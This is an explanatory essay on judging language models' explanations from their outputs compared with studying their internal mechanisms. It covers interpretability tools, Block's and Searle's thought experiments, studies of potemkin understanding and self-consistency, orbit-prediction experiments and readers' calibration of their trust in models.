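# Judging a language model's explanations from outside and knowing the process that produced them

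## What a reader of the text can judge and what stays hidden

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. They explain things, answer follow-up questions and describe their own reasoning, and people mostly judge them by reading what they write. This is outside judgement, an assessment based only on a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also get evidence by recording every number the program computes on the way from input to output. This computation is the model's internal process, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what it does.

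Suppose someone asks a model to explain quantum entanglement. It answers that two particles can share one joint state, that no pair of separate descriptions captures that state, and that measurements on the particles come out correlated even at a great distance, although nobody can use the correlation to send a message. This is a good answer, and many readers would say that the model understands entanglement. But that verdict runs together three questions:

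- Is the explanation true? A physicist can check it against a textbook, and it makes no difference who or what wrote it.
- Can the model use the concept, for instance to predict the result of an unfamiliar experiment? One good paragraph is weak evidence here, since the internet is full of good paragraphs about entanglement. Setting the model entanglement problems gives better evidence.
- Does the model's account of itself match its process? If it adds that it "pictured two linked coins", reading the sentence more closely will not help. Someone has to change the input and watch what happens, or look inside.

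*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of systems that take actions as well as generate text, describes a "knowing-doing gap" between what models state in text and what they do as agents. It also warns that small changes to a test can mislead the models.

### From tokens to next-word scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. For each token, the model looks up a long list of numbers learned in training. This list does not yet depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets the same list in a sentence about money as in one about fishing.

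This list starts off the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: the stream at "bank" produces a query, earlier positions produce keys, and where a key matches the query well the model copies information from that position and adds it in. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how "water", "mud" and "fish" can in this way push "bank" towards the riverbank. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works within one position. It combines what attention has brought in and adds associated facts, such as the city that goes with "Golden Gate Bridge". Leaving out some rescaling, a layer turns the stream $x$ into

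$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into one score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If there were only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A short explanation of entanglement takes a few hundred such runs.

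When the user then asks why the model answered as it did, the model generates its reply through the same loop. The reply is a self-report, a model's statement about its own reasoning or state. It can be accurate, because the model can draw on numbers it computed at earlier positions, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will be.

### Why having every number is not enough

In principle, researchers can read all of a model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and all of its activations (the lists of numbers it holds at each layer and position in the text). Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this access to having a perfect map of a brain plus an electrode on every neuron, but says the numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

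Keller and Eisenmann state the difficulty more precisely using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system covers the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical system that carries out the procedure. Engineers know a language model's hardware completely, and they wrote its matrix multiplications and chose its training objective. But they did not write the procedure that training built out of billions of parameters, and the multiplications look the same whatever that procedure is.

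Researchers therefore look for units larger than single neurons. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept or property. The usual hypothesis is that each feature is a direction, so if $h$ is the activation and $d$ the direction, $h \cdot d$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Models seem to represent many more features than they have neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This causes some interference between features. It also means that a single neuron takes part in many features, so reading a model neuron by neuron works poorly.

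A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Beckmann and Queloz cite probes that recovered longitude, latitude and historical period from Meta's Llama-2. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it.

To find out whether a model uses what an activation represents, researchers need an intervention, which means changing the activation to see whether the output changes as predicted. In the best-known case, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge instead of saying it had no physical form. This is strong evidence that the feature affects the output, but weaker evidence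 of what it does at ordinary strength, because the setting was so far outside the normal range. The researchers knew what caused this self-report because they had made the change themselves, but nothing in the text would have shown a reader the cause.

Removing a feature or component altogether is called ablation, and its results can mislead. Quanta Magazine describes "emergent self-repair", in which other parts of a model take over the function of a part that researchers have switched off. If the output stays the same after an ablation, the missing part may still have helped produce it before.

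These tools make it possible to distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which readers tend to confuse. A plausible explanation sounds reasonable to a reader, while a faithful one matches the process that produced the output. Suppose a model gives the right opening year for a bridge and says it added the construction time to the starting date, when in fact an MLP layer supplied the year directly. The explanation is plausible, even instructive, but false as a description of what happened. An explanation can also be faithful but useless to readers, such as an exact list of the thousands of numbers that affected the output. Much of current training also relies on human raters, who can reward only what they see in the text.

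### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to address how much the process behind a text could matter if the text were perfect. He was arguing against a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

1. Consider every sequence of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite.
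2. A team of programmers picks out the sequences that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them. For consistency they might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and prints the fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

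The machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator types, so it meets the definition. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

The argument shows that good replies, even to every possible question, do not by themselves make a system intelligent, and that how the system produces them matters. It does not show that an intelligent system must work the way people do, and Block says that Martians with a very different psychology could be as intelligent as we are. He rules out one kind of process and admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" that process lacks.

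Block considers the obvious objection that the machine would be too large to build. There are perhaps $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences, so for an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences the machine would need $10^{1500}$ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute.

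Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine that answers from stored conversations could keep talking. Speech carries roughly 17 bits per second (200 words a minute at 5 bits a word), and each further bit doubles the number of conversations to store, so a memory of $N$ bits covers only about $\log_2 N / 17$ seconds. If the whole universe were filled with storage at one bit per Planck volume, a very generous density, the machine would last 37 seconds. A universe ten times older would add about half a second. Accounting for the time signals take to cross the memory lowers the limit to 27 seconds. Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is no objection to the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's.

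Block seems right about the definition, and Shieber about the evidence. No system has sustained a long, open conversation by looking up its replies in a complete table. Language models have billions or trillions of parameters, far too few to store even a small fraction of such a table, so they must compute many of their replies from something more compact.

But this doesn't exclude the smaller hybrid that Block already imagined, which combines some stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. Real models do contain similar material. Beckmann and Queloz list fragments memorised word for word and shortcuts based on shallow correlations, alongside more general mechanisms. The serious alternative to understanding is therefore a patchwork that does well on familiar questions and fails on odd ones. Asking a wider range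 of questions can expose a patchwork, but not Block's table, which is constructed to pass every test.

Even then, a reader has to interpret the failures. Keller and Eisenmann describe a classic test in which someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that holds popcorn, and the model must say what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, passed many tests of this kind but failed many versions with a small change, such as making the bag transparent, which looks like memorisation. Later researchers found that spelling out what the change implied (that the person can see the popcorn) removed many of the errors. The model may therefore have had more trouble working out what the change implied than reasoning about beliefs.

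### Searle's room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines a man who knows no Chinese locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out when certain shapes come in. To people outside, the incoming shapes are questions about a story and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

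The most common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. A defender can insist that two systems now share one head. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in the second is the good answers, and whether those are evidence of understanding is the point in dispute. His argument depends heavily on the premise that a person must share in any understanding that occurs in a system he carries out. Searle finds this obvious, his critics deny it, and the thought experiment doesn't settle who is right.

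Block's argument counts against one very crude program, which we could distinguish from better ones by looking inside. If Searle is right, looking inside a model cannot help show that it understands, because we would find only more computation.

### Three views of what understanding takes

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about what "understanding" requires, so it helps to know which requirement a speaker has in mind.

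Some hold that broad competence is enough for understanding. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, trace this view to Turing and include the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who would drop the phrase "fake understanding" until someone can say how to tell it from real understanding. Cappelen and Dever (2025) go furthest in *Going Whole Hog*, where they argue that models like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs and intentions. They base this on plain observations, such as that the models answer questions and make suggestions. They say that people who start instead from low-level details, such as that a model is just a next-token predictor, commit the "Just an X" fallacy. Block's table is the standing objection to the view that competence is enough, and the best answer is that nobody will ever encounter such a table.

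Others, including Block in a minimal way, require the right internal organisation. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they look inside models for mechanisms that connect many appearances of one thing, then facts about it, then the principles behind those facts. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues more cautiously that models are more likely to be candidates for cognition if they perform their tasks by means of internal representations. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi count themselves in Turing's camp, but they agree with Searle that his room does not understand, because its rulebook contains no model of how meanings connect. In practice, they too are asking for a certain organisation. It is hard for all of them to say which organisation counts and what an inspection would have to find. The answer may differ from task to task,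 since a model can handle one task by a general mechanism and the next by a shortcut.

The third requirement is something that no computation over text supplies. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning from it, because meaning connects words to something outside the text. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that understanding, as people ordinarily use the word, requires awareness. Searle says the room lacks intentionality, the property of being about something, which he attributes to the causal powers of brains. Others often read him as requiring consciousness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) offers a partial compromise by separating functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that people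 have, and denies that models have the second. Models that take in images and sound partly meet the demand for contact with the world. There is no agreed test for consciousness, from outside or inside.

Anyone can ask whether a particular feature caused a particular answer, or whether an explanation is true, without settling any of this first.

### Where the text is enough

Outside judgement can be enough to establish whether a claim is true, and a recent proof in mathematics is an extreme example. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane with real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no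 paper to read. The proof came only as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independent checkers had then accepted the proof. The only thing left to human judgement is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted that statement carefully. None of this depends on how Claude and Alpöge found the argument, and the proof would be just as correct if they had found it by luck.

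The proof could be checked without waiting for an explanation. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second, independently written checker checked 1,484,729 declarations without an error. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with the help of several AI models. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

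## Explaining a concept and being able to use it

When a student defines entanglement correctly in an oral exam, the examiner will usually ask a follow-up question, knowing that people memorize definitions. Follow-up questions are just as useful with a language model. Entanglement is a convenient subject for them because an examiner can easily invent states that appear in no textbook and check with a short calculation whether they are entangled.

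### Testing the entanglement explanation

A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1. Two qubits together have four basic states, and a general state of the pair combines them:

$$|\psi\rangle = a|00\rangle + b|01\rangle + c|10\rangle + d|11\rangle$$

The numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are amplitudes, and the squared size of each is the probability of finding that pair of values. The qubits are unentangled if each has a state of its own. Suppose the first has amplitudes $p$ and $q$ for 0 and 1, and the second has $r$ and $s$. Multiplying out gives $a = pr$, $b = ps$, $c = qr$ and $d = qs$, so $ad$ and $bc$ both equal $pqrs$. Conversely, if $ad = bc$, then $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ are proportional and the state splits into two factors. The qubits are therefore unentangled exactly when $ad = bc$.

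In the state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, $ad$ is 1/2 and $bc$ is 0, so the qubits are entangled. If all four amplitudes are 1/2, both products are 1/4 and the qubits are unentangled. If the last amplitude is −1/2 instead, $ad$ is −1/4 while $bc$ is still 1/4, so the qubits are entangled. Someone who only read off zeros and ones could not tell these last two states apart, because each of the four results turns up a quarter of the time in both.

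Physicists detect entanglement in the laboratory with the CHSH test, which takes its name from the initials of its four inventors. Two people, by custom Alice and Bob, each receive one particle of a pair. Alice chooses between measurements $A_0$ and $A_1$, Bob between $B_0$ and $B_1$, and every result is +1 or −1. Writing $E$ for the average product of their results, they compute

$$S = E(A_0,B_0) + E(A_0,B_1) + E(A_1,B_0) - E(A_1,B_1).$$

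If the particles carried fixed answers to all the measurements, each pair would contribute $A_0(B_0 + B_1) + A_1(B_0 - B_1)$. One bracket is always 0 and the other 2 or −2, so $S$ could not exceed 2. For the entangled state above, with measurements at suitable angles, $E$ is the cosine of the angle between Alice's setting and Bob's. If Alice uses 0° and 90° and Bob uses 45° and −45°, three of the differences are 45° and the last is 135°, which gives $S = 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, the highest value quantum mechanics allows.

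None of this lets Alice send a message. Under the no-signalling rule, the probabilities of Bob's results are the same whichever measurement Alice chooses. In this state Bob gets each result half the time, and they can see the correlation only by comparing their records.

Some questions about this material need much less than others:

- "What is entanglement, and can it carry messages?" A memorised paragraph is enough.
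- "What are the CHSH limits?" A model can recall 2 and $2\sqrt{2}$ without being able to derive either.
- "Are qubits with amplitudes 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 entangled?" They are not, since both products are 0.09. With the same numbers in the order 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3, they are. No paragraph contains the answer, though a memorised formula and some multiplication would produce it.
- "A laboratory reports $S = 3.1$. Has it sent a signal faster than light?" No. The result would conflict with quantum mechanics, but the no-signalling rule on its own allows values up to 4. To answer, the model has to know what each limit is a limit on.
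- "How soon after Alice's measurement does Bob see his probabilities change?" They don't change, and a model that names a time has accepted a false premise.

*Quantum-Audit* (2026), a set of 2,700 questions on quantum computing, includes 350 with false premises and another 350 that need a written explanation. *QuantumBench* (2025) uses about 800 multiple-choice questions with eight options each, which makes guessing less likely to succeed but still includes the right answer among the options the model sees.

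Current models should pass most tests of this kind. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (Rithvik, 2026) tested 15 models from five companies on 20 tasks, three times each. The companies' flagship models averaged 81% overall and 100% on derivations. Models did worst on numerical work, averaging 42%, though that average includes small, fast models. The study included GPT-5, which has since had several successors, so a model from late 2026 should answer the amplitude questions correctly.

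A model's success on standard physics is still easy to doubt, because the training text contains so much of it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested models on invented physics instead. They had to infer a world's rules, state them and rewrite them in a form suited to use. Only 6 of 15 runs passed. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five, and in the other two it stated the rules correctly but dropped or distorted one when rewriting them. GPT-5.5 got the content right every time but failed three runs because its set of rules was bloated, repetitive or missing cross-references that the instructions asked for. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed once. Five runs per model are far too few to rank the models, but Claude's two failures clearly show that a model can state a rule correctly and then mishandle it.

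### The keystone argument

Exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a formal argument about when we can learn anything about a model from an exam.

- $X$ is the set of all strings relevant to a concept. For the concept of a haiku, it includes poems and attempted definitions.
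- An interpretation is a function $f: X \to \{0, 1\}$ that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct.
- $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold, including their mistaken ones.
- A keystone is a minimal set of strings $S$ such that any $f$ in $F_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ must be $f^*$.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways: some think the syllables go 5-8-5, and others think any three short lines qualify. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because both groups would accept it and only someone with the correct idea would reject it. Now suppose a model rejects that poem but also rejects every genuine haiku that mentions a cat. No person has this misconception, so nobody designed an exam to catch it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin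 story, and call each poem the model misjudges a potemkin.

In symbols, the model's $f$ agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ but differs somewhere else. Exams made for people are valid tests of models if $F_l$, the set of interpretations that models might hold, is the same as $F_h$. If it isn't, a model that scores 95% on an exam will probably score about 95% on more questions of the same kind, but we can't infer much about how it will use the concept elsewhere.

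The logic is sound, but applying it requires identifying an actual keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues chose definitions, reasoning that we trust a person who can clearly define a haiku to understand haikus.

### How often the models failed to use what they had defined

The experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task. In classification, the model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it produced an instance that met extra constraints. In editing, it changed an example to make it either an instance or a non-instance.

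In one example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When given a four-line poem missing a word that should rhyme with "out", it supplied "soft". It correctly said, when questioned further, that the two words do not rhyme.

The potemkin rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale because guessing gets half of those questions right. The researchers doubled the error rate for that task so that 1 means "no better than chance", and 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. Generation and editing have no such baseline, so 0.40 means that 40% were wrong.

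The totals also combine subjects with very different rates. The first three rows below give each subject's unweighted average of the seven models' rates, with the doubling undone. The last row gives the overall rates from the paper.

| Wrong answers after a correct definition | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
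| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The highest figure, for generation in game theory, comes from tasks such as writing a 3×3 table of payoffs in which all the numbers differ and exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal (nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A person could understand Pareto optimality well and still get such a table wrong. The classification questions on biases used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Reasonable readers can disagree about whether a worried boyfriend shows "naive cynicism". The literary failures look more damaging, since "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out", but the models work on tokens and have no direct access to sounds. A person who had only ever read English might have similar trouble.

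Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that asking for one definition is too small a test. They ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass, and then checked whether it got ten further questions right. The added classification questions made passing only a modestly better predictor of success on those ten.

The word "potemkin" depends on a comparison with people, but the experiment had no human participants. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this its main objection. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and other people can give examples of things they cannot define. The post also argues that the doubled rates look inflated, but its corrected table mistakenly halves the generation and editing rates too, which had never been doubled. Its author still thinks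 the results are some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would fail less often.

Mancoridis and colleagues defend their claim with hand-picked errors that someone who understood the concept would not make. These examples cannot replace a human baseline, and people can make surprisingly odd mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and models everyday causal problems that differed by a single word. Both could complete a problem in which the soup gets warmer but did badly on a version in which the soup is on the table and gets colder. The claim that no human would answer in this way is therefore the weakest part of the potemkin argument. The seven models defined nearly everything correctly but then got between a quarter and two fifths of the follow-up tasks wrong. That finding matters most to someone reading a model's explanation, and it does not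 depend on the claim about humans.

### Models that reject their own examples

A model with a wrong but stable idea of a haiku would make the same mistake each time. To see whether the errors were stable, Mancoridis and colleagues had each of nine models produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judge in a separate query whether each of its own answers was an example. This test needs no outside answer key because it compares each model only with itself.

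The incoherence score is the rate of disagreement, doubled for the same reason as before. It averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, or 32% disagreement, while o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 0.03. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often than it would have by chance. For at least some models, a stable misconception therefore doesn't fully explain the failures.

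The researchers extended this into an automatic procedure that works on any subject:

1. Give the model a question from MMLU, a large general-knowledge exam, and continue only if it answers correctly.
2. Have it write five new questions on the same concept and answer them.
3. Have it also write a version of each answer with a subtle error.
4. In fresh queries, have the same model grade the answers, and count how often its grade differs from the expected one.

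The rate was 0.62, which corresponds to 31% wrong grades. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. If the model rejects its own good answer, it misunderstood something when grading, and if it rejects a bad one, it misunderstood something when writing the answer. The procedure misses bad answers that the model accepts, which would add to the total.

That reasoning seems too quick to treat every wrong grade as a failure to understand the concept. If half the answers contain a planted error, a model that marks every answer "correct", or every answer "incorrect", will be wrong half the time and score 1, the same as guessing, however well it understands the subject. A strong leaning towards either grade could produce scores like Llama 3.3's 0.82 and Gemini 2.0's 0.86. It might also explain why o3-mini scored 0.66 here even though it hardly ever disagreed with its own examples,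 a result that puzzled the LessWrong author.

### What newer models do

Later experiments found leanings of this kind. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and used a program to make a false copy of each by deleting a phrase or swapping in related but wrong words. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others caught most of the false definitions but rejected many true ones, sometimes with invented reasons. The researchers had expected the opposite, that models would recognise the correct definitions and miss the subtle errors. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception among the models and leaned towards leniency, often noticing a problem and accepting the definition anyway.

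Some of those rejections may be reasonable. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable used to set "the structure of a neural network and how it is trained", but an expert could object that other kinds of machine learning have hyperparameters too. The experiment measures agreement with the standard's wording, which only partly overlaps with understanding the terms. Still, it gives a practical reason to be cautious about any test in which a model grades explanations.

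*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) repeated the comparison of a model with itself on 491 concepts and ten models, most of them newer. Its scale runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. When a model gave a valid example of a concept and then judged it, agreement averaged 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.91 and GPT-5.2 at 0.86. Scores were much lower on other tests. In one, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answered it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this test, with a margin of error that included chance.

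Consistency did not guarantee correctness either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the consistency scores with a collection of medical cases in which doctors had confirmed that a model's answer was wrong. The more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ordinary exam performance. This is a correlation across ten models in one field, so it does not establish that consistency does harm. But a model that applies a wrong idea consistently can still get a perfect score on a test that compares it only with itself.

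The gap between knowing and using also depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models identify what a character in a story knows with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On the SimpleToM benchmark, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. A Llama model identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but got only 27.5% of the applied questions right. On a second benchmark, OpenToM, the gaps were between about −1 and 8.5 points, and on part of a third, a Qwen model did better on the applied questions. Part of the SimpleToM gap could be closed, so some of the models had an ability that the original questions didn't bring out, as with the bag of popcorn.

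### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

The potemkin tasks are small and varied, which makes it hard to say what a model had learned in place of the concept. Physics offers a cleaner case. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, accurately enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies,

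$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same law covers many problems that ellipses don't. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, investigated whether a model that learns to predict orbits also picks up the law behind them.

Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, only on coordinates from ten million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its predictions of the next position were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in systems outside its training data.

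Then they trained it a little further on a new task, to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces and had the model fill in the rest, which it did badly. They also trained it on force magnitudes from thousands of other systems and ran a symbolic regression on its predictions, a search for the formula that fits them best. On five samples of test data, the search returned five different formulas. Two of them were

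$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

The first does not include distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true state of the system, meaning its masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

One could object that the comparison is unfair because the coordinates barely reveal the planet's mass, on which the force depends. A planet in these simulations has at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known force values from each test system in the training data. For our own solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the planet's mass made no difference. They also repeated the experiment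 with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal their masses, and the search again returned a wrong law, $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

The strange formulas deserve less weight than the bad predictions, because symbolic regression always returns some formula. If the predictions follow no simple law, it will fit their errors with whatever operations it has. So the five formulas are good evidence that the model was not applying Newton's law, but they give little reason to think it was applying five other laws or computing cosines of cosines.

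Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test that did not rely on formulas. They made 100 small datasets, each with an output that was a simple function of the system's true state, and trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset. A model that organised its predictions around the state should give similar outputs for similar states. This model often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

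Results on the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. Networks trained on lists of moves chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right legal next moves. It had recovered about as much of the position as its original task required. The Othello training still helped on the new task of saying which player had more pieces, where a transformer with that training reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for one without it.

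An earlier experiment by Vafa and others had a similar outcome. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a model trained on New York taxi journeys that gave usable directions, even though the street map implied by its behaviour contained flyovers and connections that do not exist. Ordinary trips would never have exposed the errors in this map, but the model began to suggest impossible routes once the prompt included closures and diversions.

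The orbit result alone doesn't show how ChatGPT or Claude would perform, since they have read Newton's law many thousands of times. Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a small version of the task. They gave each model a planet's coordinates at 450 points in time, with a number attached to ten of them, and asked it to supply the missing numbers. The numbers were force magnitudes, but the prompt did not say so. Most of the predictions were poor. The models could certainly have stated the law if asked, so they failed to recognise where it applied. Recognising where a concept applies is part of using it, but this test was harder than the one the small transformer faced, because that model had extra training on the forces.

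The failure may not be inherent in learning from orbits. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lemos and others in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design did recover the law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the plain transformer failed and calls the reason still unclear.

### Longer explanations and more trust

Most people who read a model's explanation don't then test the model on new problems. They decide from the text how much to believe it, and experiments suggest that they attend to some of the wrong things. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own internally measured confidence. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and readers of its explanation put the chance at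 80%, the gap is 20 points. The study also measured the discrimination gap, which is the difference between how well the models and the people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A wrong answer about Bob's qubit would presumably seem more credible with another paragraph on the history of the CHSH test. It is reasonable to judge people this way, because someone who can talk at length about a subject usually knows something about it, but a model can easily produce another paragraph whether or not its answer is right.

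When the researchers rewrote the explanations so that the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. So the models had usable information about how likely they were to be right, which their normal writing didn't include. Once the text included it, readers judged better without learning any physics or looking inside a model.

### What more questions can settle

Suppose a model correctly answers a thousand new amplitude questions, some of them with minus signs. It cannot be reciting a paragraph or going by whether the zeros and ones look correlated, since that check would fail on the state with the flipped sign. This may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the model for such questions.

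Several procedures would still fit the answers. The model might multiply out $ad$ and $bc$, compare the ratio $a/b$ with $c/d$, or work out what Bob's qubit looks like on its own and check whether it has a definite state. An examiner can sometimes tell these apart. The ratio method fails when $b$ or $d$ is zero, so repeated errors on states like $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ would suggest the model was using it. But a model that used ratios and handled the zeros separately would give the same answers as one that multiplied, and no further question about amplitudes could distinguish them. Block's table of stored conversations is the extreme case.

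On some views of understanding, the choice between such procedures matters a great deal. Beckmann and Queloz reserve the term "principled understanding" for a model that no longer relies on memorised facts but on a compact circuit that connects them. A thousand correct answers would be evidence of such a circuit, but finding it requires inspecting the model. Probes alone may not be enough, because they can sometimes recover several different descriptions of the same situation from a model's activations. Partly for this reason, Vafa and colleagues studied how models adapt to new tasks.

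## How a network adds numbers and how it says it does

Researchers have found a compact circuit of this kind in a network small enough to analyze almost completely. The network does modular addition, in which the count returns to the start once it passes the largest number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

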